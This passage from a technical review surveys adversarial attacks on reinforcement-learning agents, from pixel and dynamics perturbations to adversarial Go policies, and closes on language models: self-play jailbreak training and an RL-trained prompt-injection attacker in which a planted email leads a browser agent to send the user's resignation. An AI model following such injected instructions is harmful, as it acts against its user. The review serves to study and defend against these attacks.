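Similar losses can have different causes. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of ε, the adversary can make two states look identical only if their observations differ by at most 2ε in every input. In Pong, moving the ball changes some pixels by far more than 2/255, so the disturbed picture still shows where the ball is, and a person could easily play from it. The agent had the information it needed, so its fall from the highest possible score, 21, to the lowest was a fault of its network. Zhang and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty on changed decisions, and it still scored 21 under attack.

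When the agent observes a feature vector, the correct action can depend entirely on one small number. A pole leaning slightly to the left needs the opposite push from one leaning slightly to the right, and a small error in the angle turns one reading into the other. The false reading is then exactly what the agent would see in a different real state, as in the two-state example, so even a better network cannot recover the true angle from that number alone. One wrong push near the upright position does little harm, but the adversary can repeat the error at every step.

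Even so, such overlaps don't always lower the agent's return. With the same penalty, one of Zhang and colleagues' pendulum agents kept its full 1,000 points at the limit of 0.3. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, their best DDPG agent under attack scored 1,609, about half its clean return. It isn't clear how much of that remaining loss a better policy could avoid, because nobody knows the highest possible return under attack.

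The features also make the limits hard to compare. If normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is common, the limit of 1.5 on Reacher is large. For a normally distributed feature, it lets the adversary report an average value as one from the top 7%. A single ε applies to every feature, though a limit of 0.05 may matter little for one and a great deal for another. Someone who knows the real sensors could set a separate limit for each from its measured error, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues intended when they defined $B(s)$ as a task-specific set.

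### What a norm leaves out

A norm limit on changes to an image is meant to keep them hard to notice. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests whether the limit correctly identifies such changes. Korkmaz altered images from five Atari games in six simple ways that used no knowledge of the agent: changed brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, a change of perspective, and compression artefacts. The comparison was an optimised attack that looks for the smallest pixel change that alters the agent's action.

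Korkmaz measured how visible each change was using a perceptual distance, which compares an image-recognition network's responses to the original and altered pictures and roughly follows human judgement. In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and alteration, the simple alteration produced a smaller perceptual distance than the optimised attack. In 24 of them it did at least as much damage, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist removed 99.7% of the score that the agent could lose.

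These changes rank very differently when measured by a norm. Shifting a white ball by one pixel on a black background changes the pixels at its edge by the full range, which is 255 times the limit in Zhang and colleagues' Atari tests. A proof that an agent is safe within that limit therefore doesn't cover a camera mounted at a slight angle.

Korkmaz also argues that agents trained to resist norm-limited attacks are more fragile than ordinary ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In the direct comparison, on BankHeist and Pong, most alterations ruined all the agents, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Blur was an exception, but it contradicted Korkmaz's claim. In BankHeist, Zhang and colleagues' kind of agent lost 0.3% of the score it could lose, while the ordinary agent lost 98%. The evidence for greater fragility comes from tests that varied the strength of the alterations. For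 example, brightness shifts of between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent collapse and barely affected an ordinary one. These results support the narrower conclusion that resistance to attacks limited by one norm doesn't reliably carry over to changes outside that norm.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to norm limits for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that many defences look strong because norm-limited attacks can hardly change what a picture means. In driving-simulator images, an attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 15/255 added visible noise but did not move the pedestrians. Their attack, SHIFT, produces a believable view of a different situation using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

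SHIFT has two versions. One alters the current view while keeping it consistent with what happened before, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other shows the agent a continuous sequence of false views in which the car has already passed the crossing. Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT cut agents' returns by more than 50% in various environments and broke every defence they tested. The attack assumes a powerful adversary who sees the true state in real time and knows both the agent's policy and its defences.

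An agent cannot detect the attack by inspecting the disturbed image if that image is a genuine view of another state. Earlier frames may help if the attacker altered only the current one, for example by showing a pedestrian who is now missing. If the attacker has supplied a consistent false history, the agent needs independent evidence, such as a second sensor. An agent without memory faces the two-state problem again, with whole scenes in place of labels.

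Without a norm limit, the adversary needs some other limit. If it can show the agent any state at any time, observations carry no reliable information and the agent might as well ignore them. Sun and colleagues propose requiring perturbed observations to be realistic. They call a state valid if some policy can reach it, and a perturbed observation realistic if it is close enough to a valid state. A perturbed observation changes the meaning if a valid state nearest to it is not the true state. This last definition is broader than a defender needs, because it includes observations in which only a distant cloud has moved, and the only changes that matter are those that call for a different action.

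Realism is also difficult to measure. Nobody can list all the valid states of a driving simulator, so Sun and colleagues approximate the distance to them with a second network trained to spot unusual images. Two research groups with different detectors would enforce different limits. By contrast, anyone can compute a norm exactly, and existing proofs of robustness depend on norms.

Recent work on defences still mostly uses norms to bound attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives norm-bounded noise on features or pixels as its example of an observation attack. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) cites SHIFT and states that it did not test such attacks.

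## Attacks on actions, states and environment dynamics

A dynamics attack, unlike a false observation, can do harm even if the agent's decision stays the same. The harm can also last longer. Schott and colleagues point out that one disturbance to the transition can change all the later states of an episode.

### Four points in a step

Suppose a self-driving car accurately observes a 20-metre gap in the next lane and decides to steer 5 degrees to the right. Schott and colleagues distinguish four points at which an adversary can still interfere.

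| Entry point | In the lane change | What the agent knows when it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The adversary changes the steering to 7 degrees | The traffic, but not the angle the car will really apply |
| State before the transition | After the decision, the adversary moves a nearby car and the gap shrinks to 12 metres | The traffic as it was a moment ago |
| Transition rule | The adversary makes the car behind speed up during the manoeuvre | The traffic and its own command, but not how the traffic will behave |
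| State after the transition | When the manoeuvre is over, the adversary moves a car into the lane ahead | The traffic for this decision, and the moved car before the next one |

Moving a car before the transition can be the same physical act as moving it afterwards, but the two attacks differ in whether the agent can observe the change before it acts. Quick reactions help only if the car is moved after the transition, because before the transition the agent has already chosen its action.

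An action disturbance is a restricted kind of transition disturbance. If the adversary replaces action $a$ with $a'$ with probability $\Psi(a' \mid s,a)$, the agent experiences the transition function

$$T'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} \Psi(a' \mid s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a')$$

Replacing the agent's action always produces an average of outcomes that the agent could have produced itself in that state. Some attacks on the dynamics can't be reproduced this way, because no steering command puts ice on the road or makes the car behind accelerate. Replacing the action also changes the reward if the reward depends on the action, for instance through a penalty for energy use, and the formula leaves this out.

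Delays don't fit the formula. If the car carries out each command half a second late, the next state depends on an earlier action as well as the current one. To make the process Markov again, the modeller has to add the commands not yet carried out to the state.

Moving a car also changes the camera image, but this is still a dynamics attack because the observation function $O$ stays the same and the image accurately shows the new state. A second sensor, such as radar, would agree with the camera. A sticker on a stop sign is harder to classify. It changes the state if the model's state includes the sign's appearance, but it alters $O$ if the state lists only positions and speeds. In both cases, a designer choosing a defence should treat the sticker as an observation attack, because it can do harm only by changing the agent's decision.

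### The robust decision process

Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the 2005 theory of robust decision processes, in which the adversary picks the transition function from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. In its simplest form, the best worst-case value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contains the next-state probabilities that the adversary may choose after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

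This equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this makes the problem solvable. Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem in which its "actions" are next-state probabilities. It can find the most damaging choice for each state separately, and these choices always combine into a permitted transition function. Applying the equation's right-hand side repeatedly therefore leads to the correct values, as it does for observation attacks.

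A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so the adversary's choices for two actions in the same state may be linked. The agent may then have to choose actions at random to do best. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 73%.

Without any such independence, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Grand-Clément proves this using a map of one-way roads. The agent earns a reward only at its starting point, so the adversary tries to delay its return for as long as possible. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each place must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out. The longest possible delay is a round trip that visits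 every other place once, so finding the worst case would settle whether such a trip exists, a question known to be NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that non-rectangular sets also lack an update that shrinks the error on each pass.

Rectangularity can make the worst case much worse than anything that could really happen. Suppose a car must cross two bridges. It loses 10 points on the first bridge if the wind is from the left, and 10 points on the second if the wind is from the right. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between the bridges, so the worst case is −20. If the wind keeps one direction, the worst case is −10. A detour that always loses 15 points looks better than the bridges under the rectangular set, but it is the wrong choice if the wind is steady.

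One remedy is to give the adversary a single budget for the whole transition function, so that a large change in one state leaves less for the others. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this as its example of a non-rectangular set. Such sets can be less pessimistic, but according to the paper, the guarantee on how much return the learner loses compared with the best policy is likely to be weaker. Some trade-off of this kind is probably unavoidable, since Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that ensures the convenient properties.

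### Forces chosen at every step

These exact methods need a table of states, so they cannot be used on most robots. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), by Pinto and colleagues, replaces the search over $\mathcal{U}$ with a second network, the adversary. At each step, the agent and the adversary observe the state and act at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. The agent receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. Training alternates between the two networks.

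Pinto and colleagues reasoned that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. An agent that withstands forces chosen to disrupt it should also withstand a floor with different friction, even if the designers never specified that friction might change.

They trained 50 agents per task with different random starting points. The table gives the clean return of the best agent from each method.

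| Task | Adversary's forces | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 components, on the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 components, on the torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 3 components, on the body's centre | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 2 components, on the foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D | 4 components, on both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

On Swimmer and Hopper, RARL agents did better on average than ordinary ones, but the best RARL agent did slightly worse than the best ordinary one. The higher average therefore came from better results in the weaker runs.

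To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues first froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL agents did better, as expected, since they had trained against the same kind of force. A harder test changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed fixed in training. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL agents got clearly higher rewards than ordinary agents for most combinations of mass and friction. This supports the idea that forces can stand in for modelling errors. It doesn't show that the forces have to be well chosen, because the ordinary agents had trained with no disturbance, and random pushes might have produced part of the gain.

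Some of the learned forces were unintuitive. When the cart under the pendulum was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The agent then had to speed up to keep the pole balanced, which could take the cart out of bounds. The agent could have corrected a push in the opposite direction more easily, by slowing down.

Recent successors keep this design and still rely on hand-set limits. *UACER* (2025) tunes the adversary's strength separately for each task and caps its force so that the agent's policy doesn't collapse. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticized such methods for assuming a well-chosen uncertainty set, and aims to train a useful agent even when the adversary can pick unrealistically hard conditions.

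*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) repeats both of the original robustness tests on four simulated control tasks, with five runs each. It trains a new adversary against each frozen agent, which is a stronger test than replaying old disturbances, and separately varies friction, mass and joint damping. It reports that its method, RACER, is more robust to changed dynamics than the methods it was compared with, and gains robustness faster in the first 50 to 80 rounds of training. However, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) cautions that learned adversaries often produce only narrow, local robustness, with no guarantee over a whole set of environments.

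### Disturbed actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give the adversary access only to the agent's actions. They define two processes, each controlled by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

- In the probabilistic process, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$.
- In the noisy process, the environment always receives a blend of the two, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's action.

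Suppose the agent chooses to steer 5 degrees right, the adversary chooses 30 degrees left, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the probabilistic process, the car steers 5 degrees right with probability 0.9 and 30 degrees left with probability 0.1 at each step. In the noisy process, it steers 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 degrees right at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

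The two processes also differ in their optimal policies. In the probabilistic process, either the agent's action $a$ or the adversary's action $\bar{a}$ takes effect at each step, so the expected value of a step is $(1-\alpha)Q(s,a) + \alpha Q(s,\bar{a})$. The best $a$ doesn't depend on $\bar{a}$, and there is a deterministic optimal policy. In the noisy process, the value is $Q(s, (1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a})$. The adversary can tailor its action to a predictable agent, so the agent may do better by randomising.

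Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic process is a robust decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set over rewards and transitions. The designer supplies one number instead of a list of possible environments, but the set includes only changes that a different action could cause.

They tested the idea with DDPG agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They tuned the settings on Hopper, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 with five runs per configuration, then used the chosen settings on other tasks. The probabilistic version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version's performance varied erratically with small changes in its settings. On most tasks, both versions beat ordinary training, with and without disturbances. On the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because an adversary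 of that strength makes balancing impossible. The main tests changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones, so they are better evidence of robustness to accidents than of robustness to an attacker who looks for the worst action.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such attackers. Their myopic attack, MAS, follows the gradient of the agent's own value estimate, this time with respect to the action:

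$$\delta_t = \Pi_b\big(-\eta\,\nabla_a Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The adversary adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the action. The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi_b$ shrinks the disturbance to fit the limit $b$ for that time step. For agents without a $Q$ network, the attack uses the policy's action probabilities in place of $Q$ values, which assumes that the agent prefers actions with high returns.

The look-ahead attack, LAS, has a total budget $B$ for a window of several steps and decides when to spend it:

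1. It runs a copy of the agent in a copy of the environment to the end of the window.
2. At each simulated step, it computes the disturbance that the gradient suggests.
3. It shrinks these disturbances until their combined size fits $B$, which leaves the most for the steps with the largest gradients.
4. It applies only the first disturbance to the real agent, subtracts the cost from $B$, and plans again.

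An attacker of the car could save its budget until another vehicle is alongside. Lee and colleagues report that LAS reduced returns significantly more than MAS with the same total budget. Part of this advantage comes from concentrating the disturbance, so the advantage may shrink if the hardware limits how far the steering can move in one step. LAS also needs the agent's parameters and a simulator that can be set to the current state. Its simulated agent takes undisturbed actions, so each plan leaves out how earlier disturbances would change later states. Planning again at every step corrects some of this error.

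Lee and colleagues wrote in 2019 that research had relatively neglected attacks on actions, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) still calls robustness to these attacks less explored. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) studies an adversary that multiplies actions by factors fixed for the whole episode, as a worn motor might. The paper says its method would need reformulating to handle delays or motors that reach their maximum force.

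### Settings chosen once per episode

A worn motor or a heavy load stays the same from one step to the next. Domain randomisation deals with such cases by drawing the simulator's settings at random before each episode. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) showed that drawing them uniformly can waste training. In one task, agents had to land a spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with a normal value of 13. Weak engines make landing harder, and below 7.5 it is impossible. Agents trained uniformly over the whole range failed with weak engines, while agents trained only between 8 and 11 did better across the full range, including at strengths not used in their training.

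Designers rarely know in advance which environment settings are hard, so Active Domain Randomization learns to find them. A group of samplers proposes settings, and the agent attempts the task in each one and in a reference environment. The more easily a classifier distinguishes the two attempts, the more reward the sampler receives. Once the agent copes with a setting, its behaviour there resembles its behaviour in the reference environment, so the reward falls and the samplers shift to other settings. On the landing task, they sampled settings almost evenly for 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until about step 800,000, and then shifted to weak ones.

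In a second task, Mehta and colleagues trained agents to push a puck with a simulated arm, mostly in easy settings, and tested them in more slippery ones outside the training range. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one test region. The method is only loosely adversarial. Schott and colleagues group it with attacks that aim to lower the return, but its samplers are rewarded for changes in the agent's behavior, even when the return stays the same.

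M2TD3, from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022), aims to train an agent that performs well under the worst-case simulator settings $\omega$. Its value network takes $\omega$ as an extra input and learns $Q(s,a,\omega)$. The method uses the gradient with respect to $\omega$ to make the environment harder, and trains the policy to raise its value under the hardest settings found. The policy takes only the state as input, so it can be used without knowing $\omega$.

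In theory, M2TD3 should have a better worst case than uniform sampling, which doesn't look for the worst case. In the paper's experiments, uniform sampling sometimes did better, in tasks where performance varied little across the set of settings. The paper suggests that the max-min problem is harder to optimise than an average. When the settings matter little, this difficulty can outweigh the benefit of optimising for the worst case.

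### How fast the environment may change

An adversary that chooses the environment's settings once, before the episode starts, can do as much damage as one that chooses them at every step. This is true if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the agent has no memory. The adversary then faces an ordinary decision process, so it has a best strategy that depends only on the current state, which it can fix in advance. The two cases differ when one setting, such as the wind on the bridges, affects many states at once, and they can also differ when the agent has a memory.

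An example from Grand-Clément shows how much memory can matter. In driving terms, an agent keeps returning to a junction where one road is clear and gives a reward of 1, and the other is blocked and gives nothing. If the adversary blocks one road for the whole episode, the agent can guess once, see the result and take the clear road from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 4.29 on average. If the adversary can switch the roads before every visit, past results don't help, and the agent can guarantee only 2.37 by tossing a coin each time. Memory also stops helping if the adversary may make each road clear at random half the time. The adversary can then hold the agent to 2.37 with a single choice, because the agent can't learn anything from past results.

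Most real disturbances lie between these extremes. Tyres wear down and roads get wet, but neither usually happens between two decisions. Zouitine and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, therefore limit how far the adversary can move the environment's settings $\psi$ from one step to the next:

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

The adversary chooses once per episode when $L = 0$, and freely at every step when $L$ is very large. If friction can range from 0.2 to 1.0 and $L$ is 0.01, the adversary takes 80 steps to move it from one end of the range to the other.

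The limit rules out the sudden reversals that make rectangular sets pessimistic, but it also makes the adversary's options depend on the current settings. If the agent can observe those settings, it can treat them as part of the state, which makes the adversary's choices independent from state to state again. Real agents often can't measure settings such as friction directly, so Zouitine and colleagues compared three versions of their method, in which the agent sees the settings, sees recent observations and actions from which it might infer them, or sees neither. On simulated robots, the methods outperformed earlier robust training when the environment changed gradually and remained robust in the usual tests with fixed settings. The designer still has to choose $L$, and a small value does not ensure robustness on black ice, where friction can drop in a single step.

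## Adversaries with no perturbation limit: game opponents and attackers of language models

Most of the attacks described so far have a size limit, such as the largest change to a pixel or the strongest push on a robot's foot. An opponent in a board game, however, may play any legal move, and no norm ranks one legal move as smaller than another. An adversary without a perturbation limit takes only the actions open to an ordinary participant in the agent's environment. The rules can still restrict it severely. For example, a Go player cannot remove the agent's stones at will or tamper with the agent's view of them.

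In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker can influence the agent only through its own play and cannot change the agent's observations, actions or rewards. The attacker can also be a neutral third party that shares the environment, as in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Observations, dynamics or neither

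The case for calling this a dynamics attack treats the opponent as part of the environment. If the opponent takes action $b$ with probability $\mu(b \mid s)$, the agent experiences the transition function

$$T_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

A hostile player changes $\mu$ and therefore $T_\mu$, but not the observation function $O$, which is consistent with how Schott and colleagues classify hostile opponents.

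Attacks by game opponents could be classed as observation attacks because some opponents, like the one Ilahi and colleagues describe, do harm by confusing the agent's network, even though what the agent sees is accurate.

One can also argue that an opponent alters neither. In a two-player game, the transition function $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ takes both players' actions as inputs, so even a strange move leaves the function unchanged. On this view, there is no undisturbed game to compare with, and the agent's clean return is undefined until someone specifies a normal opponent.

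The dynamics label is correct once somebody has chosen that normal opponent, but a designer can't tell from it whether to improve the agent's perception or its balance. Hiding the opponent from the agent is one way to find out.

### Simulated wrestling and football

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran that experiment on simulated robots trained by a form of self-play in which they competed against older versions of their opponents. The games were a football penalty shoot-out, two kinds of sumo wrestling, and a contest in which a runner tries to get past a blocker.

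The attacker controlled the opponent and could see the agent's actions but not the inside of its network. Because the agent's policy was fixed, finding the best adversary was an ordinary decision problem, as it is for observation attacks. Gleave and colleagues searched for one using PPO, with a reward only at the end of each game. Training the adversary took 20 million steps, compared with at least 680 million for the agents under attack.

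In the running game, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

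The runner did worse, as expected, when it couldn't see an ordinary blocker, but it almost always won when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary was still physically present when hidden, so its success must have come from what the runner saw rather than from obstruction.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain it either. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in sumo. In the shoot-out they won 30% to 50% of the time, so some failures there happen even without an adversary.

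In humanoid sumo, where a wrestler loses by falling over, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One agent fell in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other agents, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues link this to the adversary controlling fewer of the agent's inputs, 15 instead of 24. But four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs.

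When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. One retrained against both still lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. New adversaries then beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original, but by lying down and tripping them. The attack now worked through physical contact rather than through the runner's observations, although the permitted actions had not changed, so a designer can't permanently assign an opponent to one class.

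### A Go program that loses to a bad player

These robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger agent, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo looks ahead with a tree search, using a network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits.

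The attack assumed grey-box access, meaning the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. As it improved, it faced later versions of KataGo and then versions with more search.

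The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the adversary.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second, "cyclic" adversary against the patched program, using 14% as much compute as training KataGo took. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

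| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Both adversaries lose to amateurs because they play poor Go, and the cyclic plan works only if the other player fails to notice that the ring is in danger, which a person can easily learn to see. The ranking is therefore circular, since KataGo beats professionals, the adversaries beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversaries. Wang and colleagues treat this circular ranking as the sign of a real attack, because an adversary that won by playing better Go would just be a stronger program.

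A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games. The adversary itself transferred less well to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without retraining.

Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness that needs no norm. Let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the agent's expected return against opponent $\mu$, and $v^*$ its expected return when both sides play perfectly. The agent's exploitability is

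$$v^* - \min_\mu J(\pi,\mu)$$

Nobody can compute the minimum for Go, but any adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players draw lots for colours, so that $v^* = 0$. If an adversary wins 97% of games, the exploitability is at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1.

### Three defences in Go

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits of search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

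In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Adversary | Program's search (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
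| Same network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. That adversary needed 6% as much compute as the program it beat.

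For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training the adversary. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Given enough search, it soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it practised against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's compute, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. That adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the defence gave partial protection.

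The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the same kind of attack beat it. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never encounter a dangerous ring.

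*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs did better, lowering the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. The test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance to a known attack. Both networks in the comparison had learned from human games. KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play but gives no results against cyclic attacks.

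Defending against any one fixed adversary took few resources in these experiments, but each repair covered little. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how a repair's coverage affects the number of tests needed. Suppose a program has 1,000 weaknesses and each test tries one attack at random. If a repair fixes only the attack that revealed it, fixing everything takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the attacks form ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29 tests. A person sees the cyclic attacks as one family, but practice against one shape of ring did not protect KataGo against others.

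### Language models against trained attackers

A language model can face an opponent of the same kind. The attacker writes text, the model replies or acts on it, and the attacker may write whatever it likes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, made this into a game in which one model plays both sides:

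1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request.
2. It rewrites the request to make it more deceptive while keeping its intent.
3. The defender, the same model under different instructions, replies.
4. A separate judge model labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. Both roles learn from these labels, with opposite rewards for the outcome.

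The attacker also scores when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Each role generates private reasoning before its written output.

Liu and colleagues prove that if this contest reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe reply scores less. A defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If some prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker would send that prompt every time and push the defender's score below zero. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, and training may not reach an equilibrium. If the model samples its replies at random, the proof only constrains their average score for each prompt, so an occasional reply could still be harmful.

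They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of deceptive harmful prompts that succeeded against the largest model in four standard test sets.

| Test set | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

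Self-play outperformed training against fixed attacks on three of the four. One reason may be that self-play produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed model used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

Attacks that adapt to the model were harder to stop. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded against the largest model 76% of the time before training and 66% after. X-Teaming is an existing method that adapts its prompts, whereas training a new attacker by reinforcement learning against the finished model would be closer to the test that broke the Go defences. Liu and colleagues name two concurrent systems, AdvGame and WaltzRL, that also train models for safety through online play between agents.

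OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company defends a commercial agent that operates a web browser for its user. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent this way. The attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions, then revise and retest the draft before settling on an attack.

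In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI reports that other attacks steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that some strategies were new to its human testers. The company trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still succeed, and had released one such version to all users by December 2025. It gives no attack success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

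### Which criteria still apply

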